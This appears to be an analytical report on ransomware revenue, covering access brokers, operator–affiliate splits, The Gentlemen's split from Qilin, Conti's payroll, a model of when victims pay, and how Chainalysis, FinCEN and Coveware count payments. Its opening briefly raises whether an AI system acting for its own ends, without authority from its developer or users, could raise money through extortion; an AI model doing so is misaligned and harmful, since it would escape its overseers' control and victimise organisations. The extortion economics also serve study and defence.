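# Ransomware revenue and what has limited it

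## How ransomware makes money and how the ransom is divided

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can sell the victim the key. People also use the word loosely for all digital extortion, much of which no longer involves encryption. The victims are mostly organisations, from small firms to hospitals and carmakers, and they pay in cryptocurrency. Public blockchains record these transfers, known as on-chain payments, so analysts who can link an address to an extortion group can add up what the group receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reported that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted about $820 million in such payments in 2025. The total fell for the second year in a row, although the number of victims grew by half.

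Ransomware attacks have risen while the income from them has fallen, and analysts disagree about why. Some believe the income has reached a ceiling, because yearly payments have not exceeded a certain level even as attacks multiplied. Others expect payments to rise again after a pause. A newer question is whether an AI actor, meaning an AI system that pursues money for its own ends without authority from its developer or any user, could raise funds in the same way. This section starts with a single attack and the people who make money from it.

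### From bought access to payment

Many ransomware attacks start with access bought from initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the entry to others. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traced at least $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025. Ransom payments that year totaled nearly 58 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide to the return on buying access, because brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who aren't seeking ransom, and many ransomware groups break in themselves.

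Access is cheap and getting cheaper. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention firm, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to one victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, as automation and bulk-stolen passwords created a glut. Access that gives wide control over a large company's network still sells for more. The brokers who sell access also seem to be playing a larger part in the trade. According to figures from the incident-response firm Mandiant, summarised by the training institute SANS, earlier break-ins accounted for 30% of initial entry routes, up from 15% the year before.

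Attackers occasionally try to bribe an insider instead. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom, and then 25%, for access through his work computer, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). The report is by Veeam, which sells backup software and owns Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims. A 25% share of a $1 million ransom would be more than 500 times the average price brokers charge for access, so access to a target that attackers want badly enough is still worth a great deal.

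Attackers also use commercial criteria to choose which companies to pressure. The best recent evidence comes from The Gentlemen, a group that appeared in mid-2025 and had some of its internal chats leaked in May 2026. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes one member explaining to another that a utility with $20 million in revenue can be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an interruption hurts the utility more. The security firm Group-IB found that the group's affiliates also weighed how much legal trouble a leak would cause a company in its own country.

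Once inside, the attackers copy data that looks valuable and then, in the classic form of the crime, encrypt the systems. The victim finds a note with a contact address and a deadline. The group backs its demand with a leak site, a web page where it names victims and publishes their data. An organisation named there is called a claimed victim, whether or not it confirms the attack. These lists are an unreliable count of victims. Those who pay quickly may never appear, and the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had padded their sites in 2025 with old victims or names from rival sites.

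The two sides then negotiate the ransom. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes screenshots from the leak that appear to show one negotiation opening at $250,000 and closing at $190,000. The group's administrator had also drafted a follow-up letter, adaptable to any company, about the harm that refusing to pay would do to its operations and its standing with regulators and customers. In another case, the group broke into a British software consultancy and used its documents to attack one of its clients in Turkey. The group then offered the client proof that the break-in had started at the consultancy and encouraged the client to sue. Other groups have contacted victims' employees and customers directly. These tactics cost attackers little and make it more expensive for victims to refuse.

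Victims seldom negotiate alone. Specialist firms such as Coveware negotiate for them, estimate what the attackers are likely to do, and test the attackers' claims. If the two sides agree, the victim sends the cryptocurrency and receives a decryption key, a promise to delete the stolen data, or both. The attackers then have to turn the coins into cash. Members of The Gentlemen worried in their chats that buyers would recognise the coins as proceeds of crime.

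### What the victim pays for

When attackers lock a victim's files without stealing any data, a victim who pays is buying a key to unlock them. This is a surprisingly reliable purchase, because the victim can test the key immediately and a group whose keys fail will soon have trouble selling more. The disadvantage for the group is that a victim with good backups can restore the files without the key.

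In double extortion, attackers encrypt the victim's systems and also threaten to publish data stolen from them, so even a company that can restore every file from backups has a reason to pay. Payment now buys both the decryption key and a promise to delete the stolen data. For some years the threat of publication worked very well. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) gives three reasons: victims doubted they could work out what the attackers had taken, regulators were still adjusting to enforcing breach-notification rules, and many managers saw payment as a practical way to make the problem disappear.

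If the threat to publish was so effective, encryption might be unnecessary. In data-theft-only extortion, attackers demand money to keep stolen data private and encrypt nothing. The Clop group showed early on how much this could earn when it used a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal from more than 100 organisations in one campaign. An exploit for such a flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid and that Clop probably made tens of millions of dollars. This is plausible, since 25 payments averaging a million dollars would total $25 million.

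Mantas Sabeckis, a researcher at Nord Security, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that stealing data is faster and simpler than encrypting it, so one group can hit many victims at once. He thinks this is a large part of why attack numbers keep climbing. Data theft featured in 76% of the cases that Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026, and some of those cases also involved encryption. Google Cloud expects lower profits to push some groups to rely more on data theft.

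When a gang steals data without encrypting it, a victim who pays gets only a promise that the data will be deleted, which nobody outside the gang can verify. The affiliate who carried out the theft, the operator of the service or anyone else with access to the servers may keep copies. Police who seized the LockBit group's systems in 2024 found data that it had supposedly deleted after payment. A victim who has paid may also face a further demand, known as re-extortion. According to Veeam, 15% of Coveware's clients in theft-only cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 19% of all its clients. The overall figure includes theft-only cases, so the rate among the other clients must have been above 19%. Coveware's clients are not a representative sample of the market, but its *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports a similar pattern for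 the first quarter, when a disproportionate share of the cases that ended in payment came from groups that rely on encryption.

There are exceptions when exposing the stolen data could by itself ruin the victim. In 2026, Silent Ransom Group stole confidential records from prominent law firms. The payments it received were large enough to raise the quarter's average among Coveware's paying clients to $1.9 million, while the median payment halved.

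### Operators, affiliates and the usual split

Ransomware attackers often use software written by someone else. In ransomware-as-a-service, a group called the operator supplies the software and supporting services, and runs the brand and leak site. Attackers called affiliates use the service to carry out attacks and keep most of each ransom.

In return for its share of the ransom, an operator provides much more than the ransomware itself. In July 2025 a user of a Russian hacking forum posted login details for the affiliate panel of Qilin, one of the largest services. Researchers who viewed the panel saw a support chat, news pages, and screens for managing targets and flooding their websites with traffic, according to Cyber Daily's *Hacker infighting exposes Qilin ransomware affiliate panel*. The Gentlemen's administrator also gives affiliates access to victims' networks, drawing on a shared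 inventory that Group-IB put at about 14,700 network devices already under the group's control. The affiliate does the rest of the work, usually with help. Either the operator or the affiliate may negotiate with the victim. Qilin's support staff have bargained with victims' representatives themselves, whereas The Gentlemen leave negotiation to whoever carried out the attack.

Most services pay the affiliate 70% to 80% of the ransom and keep the rest, according to Halcyon's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group is Scaling Faster Than Any Other Group*. Nord Security gives the same range for the affiliate's share. In 2023, Qilin offered affiliates up to 80% of ransoms of $3 million or less and up to 85% of larger ones, according to SANS's summary of its published terms.

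One person rarely keeps the affiliate's whole share. Check Point Research found that several affiliates of The Gentlemen worked together on the same victim and divided their 90% of the ransom, with the administrator assigning corporate targets to teams of two or three. From a $190,000 ransom, the administrator would get $19,000 and the team $171,000, or $57,000 each for three equal partners. They might still owe part of that to a broker.

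Operators provide the brand and the software but can take the smaller share of each ransom because they spend most of their money and effort before the first attack. Once the software, the panel and the leak site exist, serving another affiliate costs very little, and every ransom that affiliate collects brings in a commission. Affiliates get the larger share because skilled intruders are scarce and can take their skills elsewhere. Some operators also charge affiliates a subscription, which a Darktrace researcher told The Record lets them profit even when no ransom arrives.

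Affiliates move between ransomware services, often many at a time. When police break up one service, its affiliates disperse and the surviving services compete to recruit them. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 51 active groups in early 2024, 85 in the third quarter of 2025 and 71 in the first quarter of 2026. The ten largest groups accounted for 71.1% of the victims listed on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, up from a low of 57%.

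The obvious way for operators to compete for affiliates is to offer them a larger share of each ransom. An operator that raises the affiliates' share from 80% to 90% halves its own income from each ransom, so its service must bring in twice as much ransom money for the operator to earn the same total. Because the split only divides what victims pay, changing it affects total ransomware revenue only if it attracts more attackers or leads them to attack more often.

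### Conti's payroll

Some groups have kept much of the work in-house. Conti was among the three largest ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021, and it is the one whose internal workings outsiders know best, because a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of its chat messages in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The messages cover almost two years. From them, Krebs on Security (2022) found that Conti had many of the departments of an ordinary small or medium-sized company, including a human-resources office that constantly interviewed candidates. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* reports that Conti also had physical offices and paid bonuses.

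Ordinary staff did not share in the ransoms. Programmers earned around $1,500 to $2,000 a month, according to *The Workaday Life of the World’s Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*, and a manager told one member that wages usually went out on the 1st and the 15th. Negotiators could take a cut of what they brought in. The group also claimed to have a journalist who would receive 5% for pressuring victims. Some employees seem not to have known what business they were in, and *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic analysis of the chats, describes the problems this caused their managers.

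A Conti programmer at the top of the pay range earned $24,000 a year, while the same study identified $83.9 million in likely ransom payments that nobody had previously attributed to the group. The study found these payments by searching the blockchain for the recurring ways in which Conti's members divided their proceeds.

Conti's members argued at length over how much to ask of each victim (Krebs on Security, 2022). They had reason to, because the group owed salaries whether or not victims paid, while an affiliate on commission carries that risk himself. Conti's chats are now more than four years old, and The Gentlemen look much leaner, closer to a partnership than to a firm with a personnel department. Check Point (2026) counts about nine named operators around one administrator, who says he built the group's control panel in three days with AI coding tools. Group-IB and Halcyon put the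 membership at roughly 20.

### The quarrel with Qilin

The ransomware group The Gentlemen began with a dispute over $48,000. The man behind it, known as hastalamuerte, had led ArmCorp, a busy affiliate crew at Qilin. On 22 July 2025 he filed a complaint against Qilin's operators on RAMP, a criminal forum that arbitrates disputes between its members.

Group-IB gives the fullest account of his case. He said that he had worked with Qilin for a month and a half and attacked 14 targets. He had demanded $500,000 from one of them. Qilin's support staff then told him that a recovery firm negotiating for the victim had approached them outside the affiliate panel and offered $60,000. He and the support staff agreed that $200,000 would be acceptable. He was then told that the chat with the recovery firm had vanished. He replied that chats do not disappear in Tox, the messaging program used, and asked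 for $48,000, 80% of the $60,000 offer. He plainly suspected that Qilin had settled with the victim without telling him and kept the whole sum, and that it might be doing the same elsewhere.

Other forum users asked why he had waited 20 days to complain. He answered, "I was busy writing my own locker, so that chats wouldn't get lost later". A locker is the program that encrypts the files. He lost the arbitration, according to Nord Security.

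Whether the quarrel caused the split is less clear than it first appears. Nord Security and Halcyon tell the story that way: a dispute over money, then a new group. Group-IB thinks hastalamuerte had already planned to leave and used the complaint to damage Qilin's name before launching a rival. Its main evidence is a sample of The Gentlemen's software that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, on 17 July, five days before the complaint. The sample already contained the address of the new group's leak site. But a delay of 20 days puts the lost deal at around 2 July, about two weeks before the upload, so the dates alone do not show that he was planning to go before he had a grievance. Group-IB's case rests on its judgement that software of that quality takes weeks or months to write, which is reasonable but hard to prove. (There is some doubt about the man as well.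 Group-IB and Check Point Research take hastalamuerte and the administrator of The Gentlemen, who signs himself zeta88, to be the same person, while KELA treats hastalamuerte as an access broker who works with the group.)

The new service's terms seem to address the complaint. In September 2025 the administrator began advertising for affiliates, promising them 90% of each ransom. Only one other large programme, RansomHub, had matched that share, according to Halcyon. He also gave up control of the bargaining, so he cannot quietly settle with a victim himself. Each ransom note gives the affiliate's own contact address, and the ransom goes to the affiliate's own wallet. If a victim writes to the administrator by mistake, he refers the victim to the affiliate.

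Affiliates responded. KELA counted 328 claimed victims for The Gentlemen from January to mid-May 2026, about 10% of the world total and second only to Qilin. Between July and September, the newer group overtook Qilin, with 383 attacks to 363, according to Nord Security figures published in Infosecurity Magazine. Its administrator may still have earned less than Qilin's operators. If both groups' victims paid equally often and in equal amounts, and Qilin's operators kept 20%, their commission would have been nearly twice his. He evidently also earns money from attacks he carries out himself, since Check Point Research tied four of the 29 Gentlemen campaigns it could examine to his own contact address.

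The affair shows why this trade depends on trust between people who have strong reasons to cheat. No court will enforce an affiliate's claim to his 80%. At least in 2023, Qilin had victims pay the affiliate first and relied on the affiliate to send on the operator's share, so the operator risked being cheated at that stage. This arrangement did not help hastalamuerte, whose alleged loss happened earlier, during the negotiation. The worst case for affiliates is an exit scam, in which an operator closes its service and keeps money that it owes them, as the operators of ALPHV did in 2024. Hastalamuerte accused Qilin of an exit scam, but Qilin continued to operate.

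Ransomware criminals rely on forums, arbitration threads and reputations instead of courts, and rivals exploit all of them. During the Qilin dispute, a user called Nova told readers that Qilin's accounts were full of FBI agents and that anyone who left money there would lose it. Cyber Daily advised some scepticism because Nova may have been speaking for a competing gang. When The Gentlemen's administrator discussed other services in his private chats, he asked what percentage they took and whether they paid. He named only two he would consider joining, and said that one of them, DragonForce, does pay its people.

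### Revenue as a product of three numbers

The income of the whole trade, or of one group, over any period is

R = N × p × m

where N is the number of victims, p the payment rate (the share of victims who pay) and m the mean payment among those who do. If 1,000 victims face a demand, 25% of them pay and the mean payment is $400,000, then R is $100 million. Let the number of victims rise by half while the payment rate falls by a third: 1,500 victims produce 250 payments, exactly as before, and revenue has not moved. Attackers can therefore set records for activity year after year and earn nothing extra.

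Groups differ in how they balance the number of victims, the share who pay, and the size of each payment. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market that had split in two. The Akira service attacked many mid-sized companies at low cost per attack, and made up for smaller demands with volume and an above-average payment rate. Other groups spent heavily on attacking a few large enterprises in the hope of very large payments. The Accellion campaign differed from both because it spread the cost of one purchase over more than 100 victims at once.

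In the formula, N and p have to describe the same population, because the payment rate depends on which victims are counted. Multiplying the number of names on leak sites by the rate at which Coveware's clients pay would produce a meaningless figure. The formula also needs m to be the mean payment. Many reports prefer the median because a few giant payments cannot distort it, but that also makes it useless for working out totals. In the second quarter of 2026, the mean payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176% while the median fell by half, so using the median would have given even the direction of the change wrong.

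### When a victim pays

Behind p stand thousands of separate decisions. A victim who weighs only its own costs will pay when

r(1 − s) + c < L0 − L1

Here r is the ransom and s is the share of it that an insurer covers, so the victim itself pays r(1 − s). The legal cost of paying is c, which covers lawyers, checks against sanctions lists and the risk of a penalty. L0 is the loss the victim expects if it refuses, and L1 is the loss it expects if it pays, since it would still have to rebuild systems, notify customers and perhaps fight lawsuits. The right-hand side is the harm that payment prevents. In Veeam's report, Ray Umerley, who oversees security at Coveware, asks company boards much the same question, which is whether payment would change the likelihood, timing or severity of future harm.

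In an invented example, a company without insurance faces a ransom demand of $0.6 million and would incur $0.1 million in legal costs by paying. It expects to lose $2.0 million if it refuses and $1.2 million, besides the ransom and legal costs, if it pays. Paying therefore costs $0.7 million and prevents $0.8 million of harm, so the company narrowly chooses to pay. The table shows how small changes in these figures can reverse the decision. Its last column gives the ransom at which the company would be indifferent between paying and refusing, which is (L0 − L1 − c) / (1 − s).

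| Situation | Cost of paying | Harm prevented | Decision | Break-even ransom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $0.7m | $0.8m | Pay | $0.7m |
| Backups cut L0 to $1.4m | $0.7m | $0.2m | Refuse | $0.1m |
| Doubts about deletion raise L1 to $1.5m | $0.7m | $0.5m | Refuse | $0.4m |
| The same doubts, with half the ransom insured | $0.4m | $0.5m | Pay | $0.8m |
| The same backups, with half the ransom insured | $0.4m | $0.2m | Refuse | $0.2m |

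Backups lower L0 because the company can recover by itself, which leaves less loss for payment to prevent. Distrust of the attackers raises L1. If the company believes there is a one-in-four chance that they will leak the data anyway or come back for more, at a further cost of $1.2 million, L1 rises by $0.3 million and payment is no longer worthwhile. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes clients who reason this way and have become more sensitive to what can go wrong after payment, especially with newer groups that only steal data.

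Attackers can also change these terms in their favor. They can try to raise L0 with a letter about regulators and lawsuits, and a reputation for supplying working keys and keeping promises lowers L1. Their simplest option is to cut r. A group that senses the company's doubts about deletion could lower its demand from $0.6 million to $0.35 million and still be paid. The victim's distrust would then reduce m and leave p unchanged. To be paid by the company with backups, the group would have to accept less than $0.1 million.

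Insurance has the opposite effect on the price. If it covers half the ransom, the doubtful company pays instead of refusing, and the break-even ransom doubles from $0.4 million to $0.8 million. The company with backups still refuses, because $0.4 million is too much to pay to prevent $0.2 million of harm. As s approaches 1, the ransom stops affecting the victim's decision, and only the insurer has a reason to negotiate it down.

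## What victims have paid each year and how it is counted

No one has a complete record of ransom payments, because many victims keep theirs secret. Chainalysis estimates the yearly total by adding up the cryptocurrency that reaches addresses it attributes to extortion groups anywhere in the world. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, adds up the payments that American financial institutions report to it as suspicious. The American figures below come from FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024*, published in late 2025.

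| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, revised | FinCEN, payments | FinCEN, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | $905m | – | – |
| 2021 | $602m | $983m | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $457m | $567m | about $620m | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1bn | $1.25bn | $1.1bn | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $814m | $892m | $734m | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820m | – | – | – |

The revised totals come from different editions of Chainalysis's yearly report. NTD's *Ransomware Payments Exceeded Record $1 Billion in 2023* gave the totals for 2020 to 2022 as of February 2024. The 2023 total is from Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), and the 2024 total is from the February 2026 edition. FinCEN's amount for 2022 is calculated from its finding that payments rose by 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023.

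Both counts peak in 2023 and fall by about 30% in 2024, but they differ in many other ways. The 2025 total is less certain than it looks.

### What blockchain tracing captures

The blockchain shows addresses instead of names. Once analysts learn that an address belongs to a ransomware group, they can see every payment it ever received and look for other addresses that the same people seem to control. Chainalysis adds up the payments to all the addresses it has identified so far. It calls the total a lower bound because it excludes ransoms sent to unidentified addresses.

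Chainalysis also leaves out Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. This gap is probably small. Over three years, FinCEN received reports of about $25.8 million in Monero ransoms, compared with about $2.0 billion in Bitcoin.

Chainalysis's total covers only ransoms, not the damage attacks cause. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransom total for that year.

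Chainalysis sells its data to investigators and to companies that must check where their customers' cryptocurrency comes from, so it has an interest in showing that tracing works. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the total. A contributor to Thomson Reuters complained that blockchain firms' estimates of crypto crime were clearly smaller than one would expect, and that the cryptocurrency industry chose the figures that made crime look negligible.

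### Why first estimates rise

Chainalysis has raised its estimate of ransomware payments in 2021 several times. Early in 2022 it had found $602 million. By May it had found just over $712 million, according to Koven (2022), who testified for the company before a US Senate committee and warned that even this was almost certainly an undercount. Schneier, in *Ransomware Payments Are Down*, quoted $765.6 million from the next edition of the company's report, and a year later the total was $983 million. The payments were already on the blockchain, but Chainalysis learned only later which addresses belonged to criminals. It then added their past income to the year in which they received it.

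The total for each later year has also risen since it was published, but by less. In the first year after publication, the total for 2021 rose by 27%, 2022 by 24%, 2023 by about 14% and 2024 by 10%. Some of the later increases may reflect a change of method. For certain crimes, Chainalysis now also counts addresses that it only suspects belong to criminals, based on patterns in their transactions.

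Chainalysis reported that payments fell by 8% in 2025, from $892 million to $820 million. This compares a total that had been growing for a year with one that was new. If the 2025 total grows by the same proportion as its predecessor, it will reach

$820m × (892 ÷ 813.55) ≈ $899m

which would be slightly more than in 2024. Chainalysis itself expects the total to approach or exceed $900 million, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* pointed out that $900 million would turn the fall into a rise of 0.89%. Comparing the two first estimates, $814 million and $820 million, also gives a rise of about 1%. The 2024 total could of course grow again too.

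The reported fall of $72 million is also smaller than a single ransom paid in 2024, when one victim gave $75 million to a group called Dark Angels. One such payment more or less could have decided whether the 2025 total rose or fell, so it is fairer to describe 2025 as flat than as falling.

Later revisions are much less likely to erase the fall from the 2023 peak. Chainalysis first put the 2024 drop at 35%, and the revised totals still show a drop of 29%. The 2025 total would have to be revised up by 52% to match the peak of $1.25 billion. That is possible, since the 2021 total grew by 63% over two years, but it would break sharply from the recent pattern of shrinking revisions. The main reason to expect such a large revision is the number of new groups, since each starts out with addresses that nobody has yet identified. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying,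 even as fewer victims pay* (2026), Check Point Research counted 42 groups that named their first victims in the third quarter of 2026.

### What American banks report

US law requires banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial institutions to report suspicious transactions. FinCEN searched the reports filed between January 2022 and 1 February 2025 for variations of the word "ransomware", then removed duplicates, false positives and unrelated sums. This left 7,395 reports on 4,194 incidents. FinCEN dated each incident by when it reportedly began. Its earlier studies used the date of the report, so their yearly totals are not directly comparable with these.

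The method misses any payment that no institution recognised or reported. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) also notes that the data cover only reported crime. The 2024 count may also omit some incidents, because institutions had only about a month to report attacks from that December before the cut-off date.

Other features of the method push the total up. FinCEN counts attempted payments as well as completed ones, and a report may include transfers between accounts or legitimate activity by the same customer. In 176 of the reports, the victim had not paid the attackers.

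FinCEN's totals are not fully consistent. Its summary puts payments for the three years at "more than $2.1 billion", but the yearly amounts add up to about $2.45 billion. It gives the total for 2013 to 2021 as $2.4 billion in one place and $1.56 billion in another. The figures are accurate enough to show that payments fell by a third, but too rough for fine comparisons.

FinCEN's totals are surprisingly high compared with Chainalysis's. In 2022, American institutions reported more in ransom payments than Chainalysis has found for the whole world. In 2023 and 2024, they reported more than 80% of Chainalysis's world total. American organisations are frequent targets, but they made up only 42% of the victims that the security firm GuidePoint counted on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026).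 American victims may pay more often or pay larger sums, and FinCEN's count may include too much. Most likely, Chainalysis also misses many payments, as it says it does, and the true world total is higher than the totals in either series.

The two counts are still useful together because they rest on different evidence. Chainalysis starts from criminals' addresses on the blockchain and FinCEN from reports about payers, so an error in attributing addresses or a change in banks' reporting habits would affect only one count. Since Chainalysis found a fall of 29% in 2024 and FinCEN one of 33%, both are unlikely to be wrong about the direction. FinCEN also found that incidents fell by only 2%, which means nearly all of the drop came from smaller sums per incident. Its analysis ends in 2024, so the 2025 total comes from Chainalysis alone.

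FinCEN has nothing to sell, but it does have a stake in the result. In its report, it stresses the value of the filings it requires from banks and describes the fall in payments as following police operations by the US government and its allies.

### How many of Coveware's clients pay

Coveware's series of payment rates is the most useful because the company has published a rate every quarter for years, based on cases it handled itself. Veeam, its parent company, gives the following rates up to the second quarter of 2026.

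| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2025 | 27% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | 23% | 19% | just over 20% | – |

The last entry comes from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), which reports a slight rise, with nearly 80% of incidents ending without a payment. Coveware considers the rise normal quarterly variation. That seems right, since the rate had also risen by three points at the start of 2026 and then dropped by four.

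The share of victims who pay began falling long before 2024. The figure usually quoted for 2019 is about 85%. At that time, most victims were paying for a key to unlock their files. Many now face only a threat to publish stolen data, and these victims pay less often. The long decline therefore reflects both a change in the crime and a greater willingness among victims to refuse the same demand.

Coveware's clients are victims who chose to hire an extortion specialist, which could bias the payment rate in either direction. A company that restores its files over a weekend has little need for a negotiator, so the clients probably include too many hard cases. But they also receive expert advice, which is usually not to pay. Veeam has a commercial interest in reports that well-prepared companies refuse to pay, because it sells backup software. These problems affect the level of the rate more than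 its trend, because Coveware has counted its own cases throughout.

In the ASCII.jp interview *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), James Finlay of Coveware warned that the total reaching criminals may hold steady or even grow while the share of victims who pay falls, if the average payment rises enough. By Coveware's figures, 23% of its clients paid an average of $680,081 in the first quarter of 2026, or about $156,000 per case when unpaid cases are included. In the second quarter only 19% paid, but the average payment rose to $1,880,612, and the amount per case more than doubled to about $357,000.

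### Why other payment rates differ

Other recent estimates run from under 8% to just over half. Most of the spread comes from differences in which victims the publishers count.

The highest figure is from Sophos, which sells security software and services. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had been attacked in the past year. A Sophos report on large companies found that just over half of those whose data the attackers had encrypted paid a ransom and recovered data, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). That share excludes victims who stopped the attack before encryption and victims of theft alone, both of whom have less reason to pay.

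In the same results, attackers encrypted data in more than half of the incidents at large companies. About half of those victims paid. If nobody else did, the payment rate for all these attacks would be a little over a quarter. This is a minimum, because some of the others may have paid to keep stolen data private, but it is much closer to Coveware's rate.

At the other extreme, the tracking project Ransomnews counts only victims whose decision became public. It examined more than 9,500 incidents since 2018 and found 1,748 such victims, of whom 244 (14%) had paid, according to DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). The rate fell from over 29% to just under 8% in 2025, and was just under 9% for the first eight months of 2026.

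These rates are almost certainly too low, because refusing to pay a criminal is better publicity than paying one. For example, Ransomnews found no declared payment to Medusa, but FinCEN has reports of 120 Medusa incidents between 2022 and 2024, with a total value of about $23.5 million. Some of those payments may have failed, but it is very unlikely that all of them did.

Chainalysis's payment rate for 2025 is 28%, close to Coveware's figure, but the two sources differ much more for earlier years. Computing reports Chainalysis's rates as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024, although Infosecurity Magazine gives 63% for 2024. By these figures, Chainalysis's rate more than halved from 2024 to 2025, while the average of Coveware's quarterly rates fell only from 30% to 24%.

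There is good reason to distrust the steeper fall. Chainalysis attributes it to the 50% rise in claimed victims, so names on leak sites apparently make up much of the denominator of its payment rate. According to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025), almost all groups offer to keep a victim off the site in return for prompt payment, or to remove the name afterwards. Leak sites therefore mainly list victims who have not paid, and adding names to them lowers the apparent payment rate even if victims are as likely to pay as before.

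Posting false names on the sites has the same effect. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* quotes Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, who found that up to 68% of the victims LockBit posted after police disrupted it were repeated or made up. More than 100 organisations appeared on two or more sites in 2024.

Chainalysis has also revised its payment rate for 2024, the starting point for measuring any decline in 2025. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* states in the heading of its ransomware chapter that less than half of the incidents recorded in 2024 led to payment. A year later, the company put the rate at more than 60%. Whatever the reason, a rate subject to such large revisions cannot support a claim that payment collapsed in 2025. A modest decline, like the one among Coveware's clients, is more plausible.

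GuidePoint's figure has the opposite problem, because it is clear who was counted but the sample is very small. The firm sells security services that include ransom negotiation. Of the 29 clients it negotiated for in the third quarter of 2026, six paid, or just under 21%. A year earlier, nine of 18 had paid. Even if these clients were a random sample of victims, six out of 29 would fit any true rate from about 10% to 38%, and nine out of 18 any rate from about 29% to 71%. These ranges overlap, so the apparent fall could be partly luck. The clients are also not a random sample. Hinton notes GuidePoint's warning that its cases lean towards severe attacks and that many of its clients have insurance.

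Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, studies a large collection of data breaches each year. In its 2026 study, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay, according to *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026).

| Publisher | Share who paid | Out of whom | Publisher's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomnews, from DCOD | just under 8% (2025) | Victims whose decision became public | Tracking ransomware incidents |
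| Veeam | 19% (Q2 2026) | Coveware's clients | Extortion response and backup software |
| GuidePoint, from Hinton | just under 21% (Q3 2026) | 29 clients in negotiations | Security services, including negotiation |
| Chainalysis | 28% (2025) | Recorded incidents, apparently including leak-site claims | Blockchain tracing |
| Verizon, from Trent | 31% (2026 study) | Ransomware victims among the breaches studied | Telecoms and security services |
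| Sophos, from Help Net Security | just over half (2026 report) | Large companies whose data attackers encrypted | Security software and services |

Firms that handle cases or study breaches report payment rates between about a fifth and a third. In an older estimate, Dan Saunders of Kivu Consulting, another incident-response firm, told Chainalysis that around 30% of negotiations in Kivu's data led to payment, which matches the average of Coveware's rates for 2024. The best current guess is probably that 20% to 30% of victims who consider paying a ransom do so. The rate among all organisations that attackers break into is unknown.

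### The size of a typical payment

The median payment differs between publishers even more than the payment rate does. For 2024, Chainalysis reported a median of $12,738, while FinCEN reported $155,257, about 12 times as much.

The main reason is that Chainalysis sees small ransoms that banks seldom report. It found three clusters of payments in 2024, with some groups, such as Phobos, typically receiving less than $1,000, others around $10,000, and others more than $100,000. Yet the median Phobos incident in FinCEN's reports from 2022 to 2024 was worth $32,500. A bank is unlikely to notice a small firm buying $800 of Bitcoin but might well notice a purchase of $30,000. FinCEN's overall median, which reflects the ransoms that institutions notice, was $124,097 in 2022 and $175,000 in 2023, so it has changed far less than the total.

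The median payment in Chainalysis's data, by contrast, rose 368% in 2025, to $59,556. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributed the rise to gangs concentrating on larger victims, while Computing suggested that victims were paying more in the hope that criminals would delete their data. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were moving towards small and medium-sized companies, which casts doubt on The Record's explanation.

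A simpler possibility is that many of the smallest payments disappeared. Suppose that in one year 400 victims pay $1,000 each, 200 pay $10,000 and 400 pay $200,000. The median is $10,000 and the total is $82.4 million. The next year, 300 of the $1,000 payments disappear and nothing else changes. The median rises to $200,000, although no victim has paid more. The number of payments falls by 30%, but the total falls by less than half a percent, to $82.1 million.

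Chainalysis's figures for 2025 follow a similar pattern, with fewer payments, a far higher median and a nearly unchanged total. The median could have risen because small payments disappeared. The figures don't prove this, but the possibility means that a higher median is not evidence that the typical victim now has to pay more.

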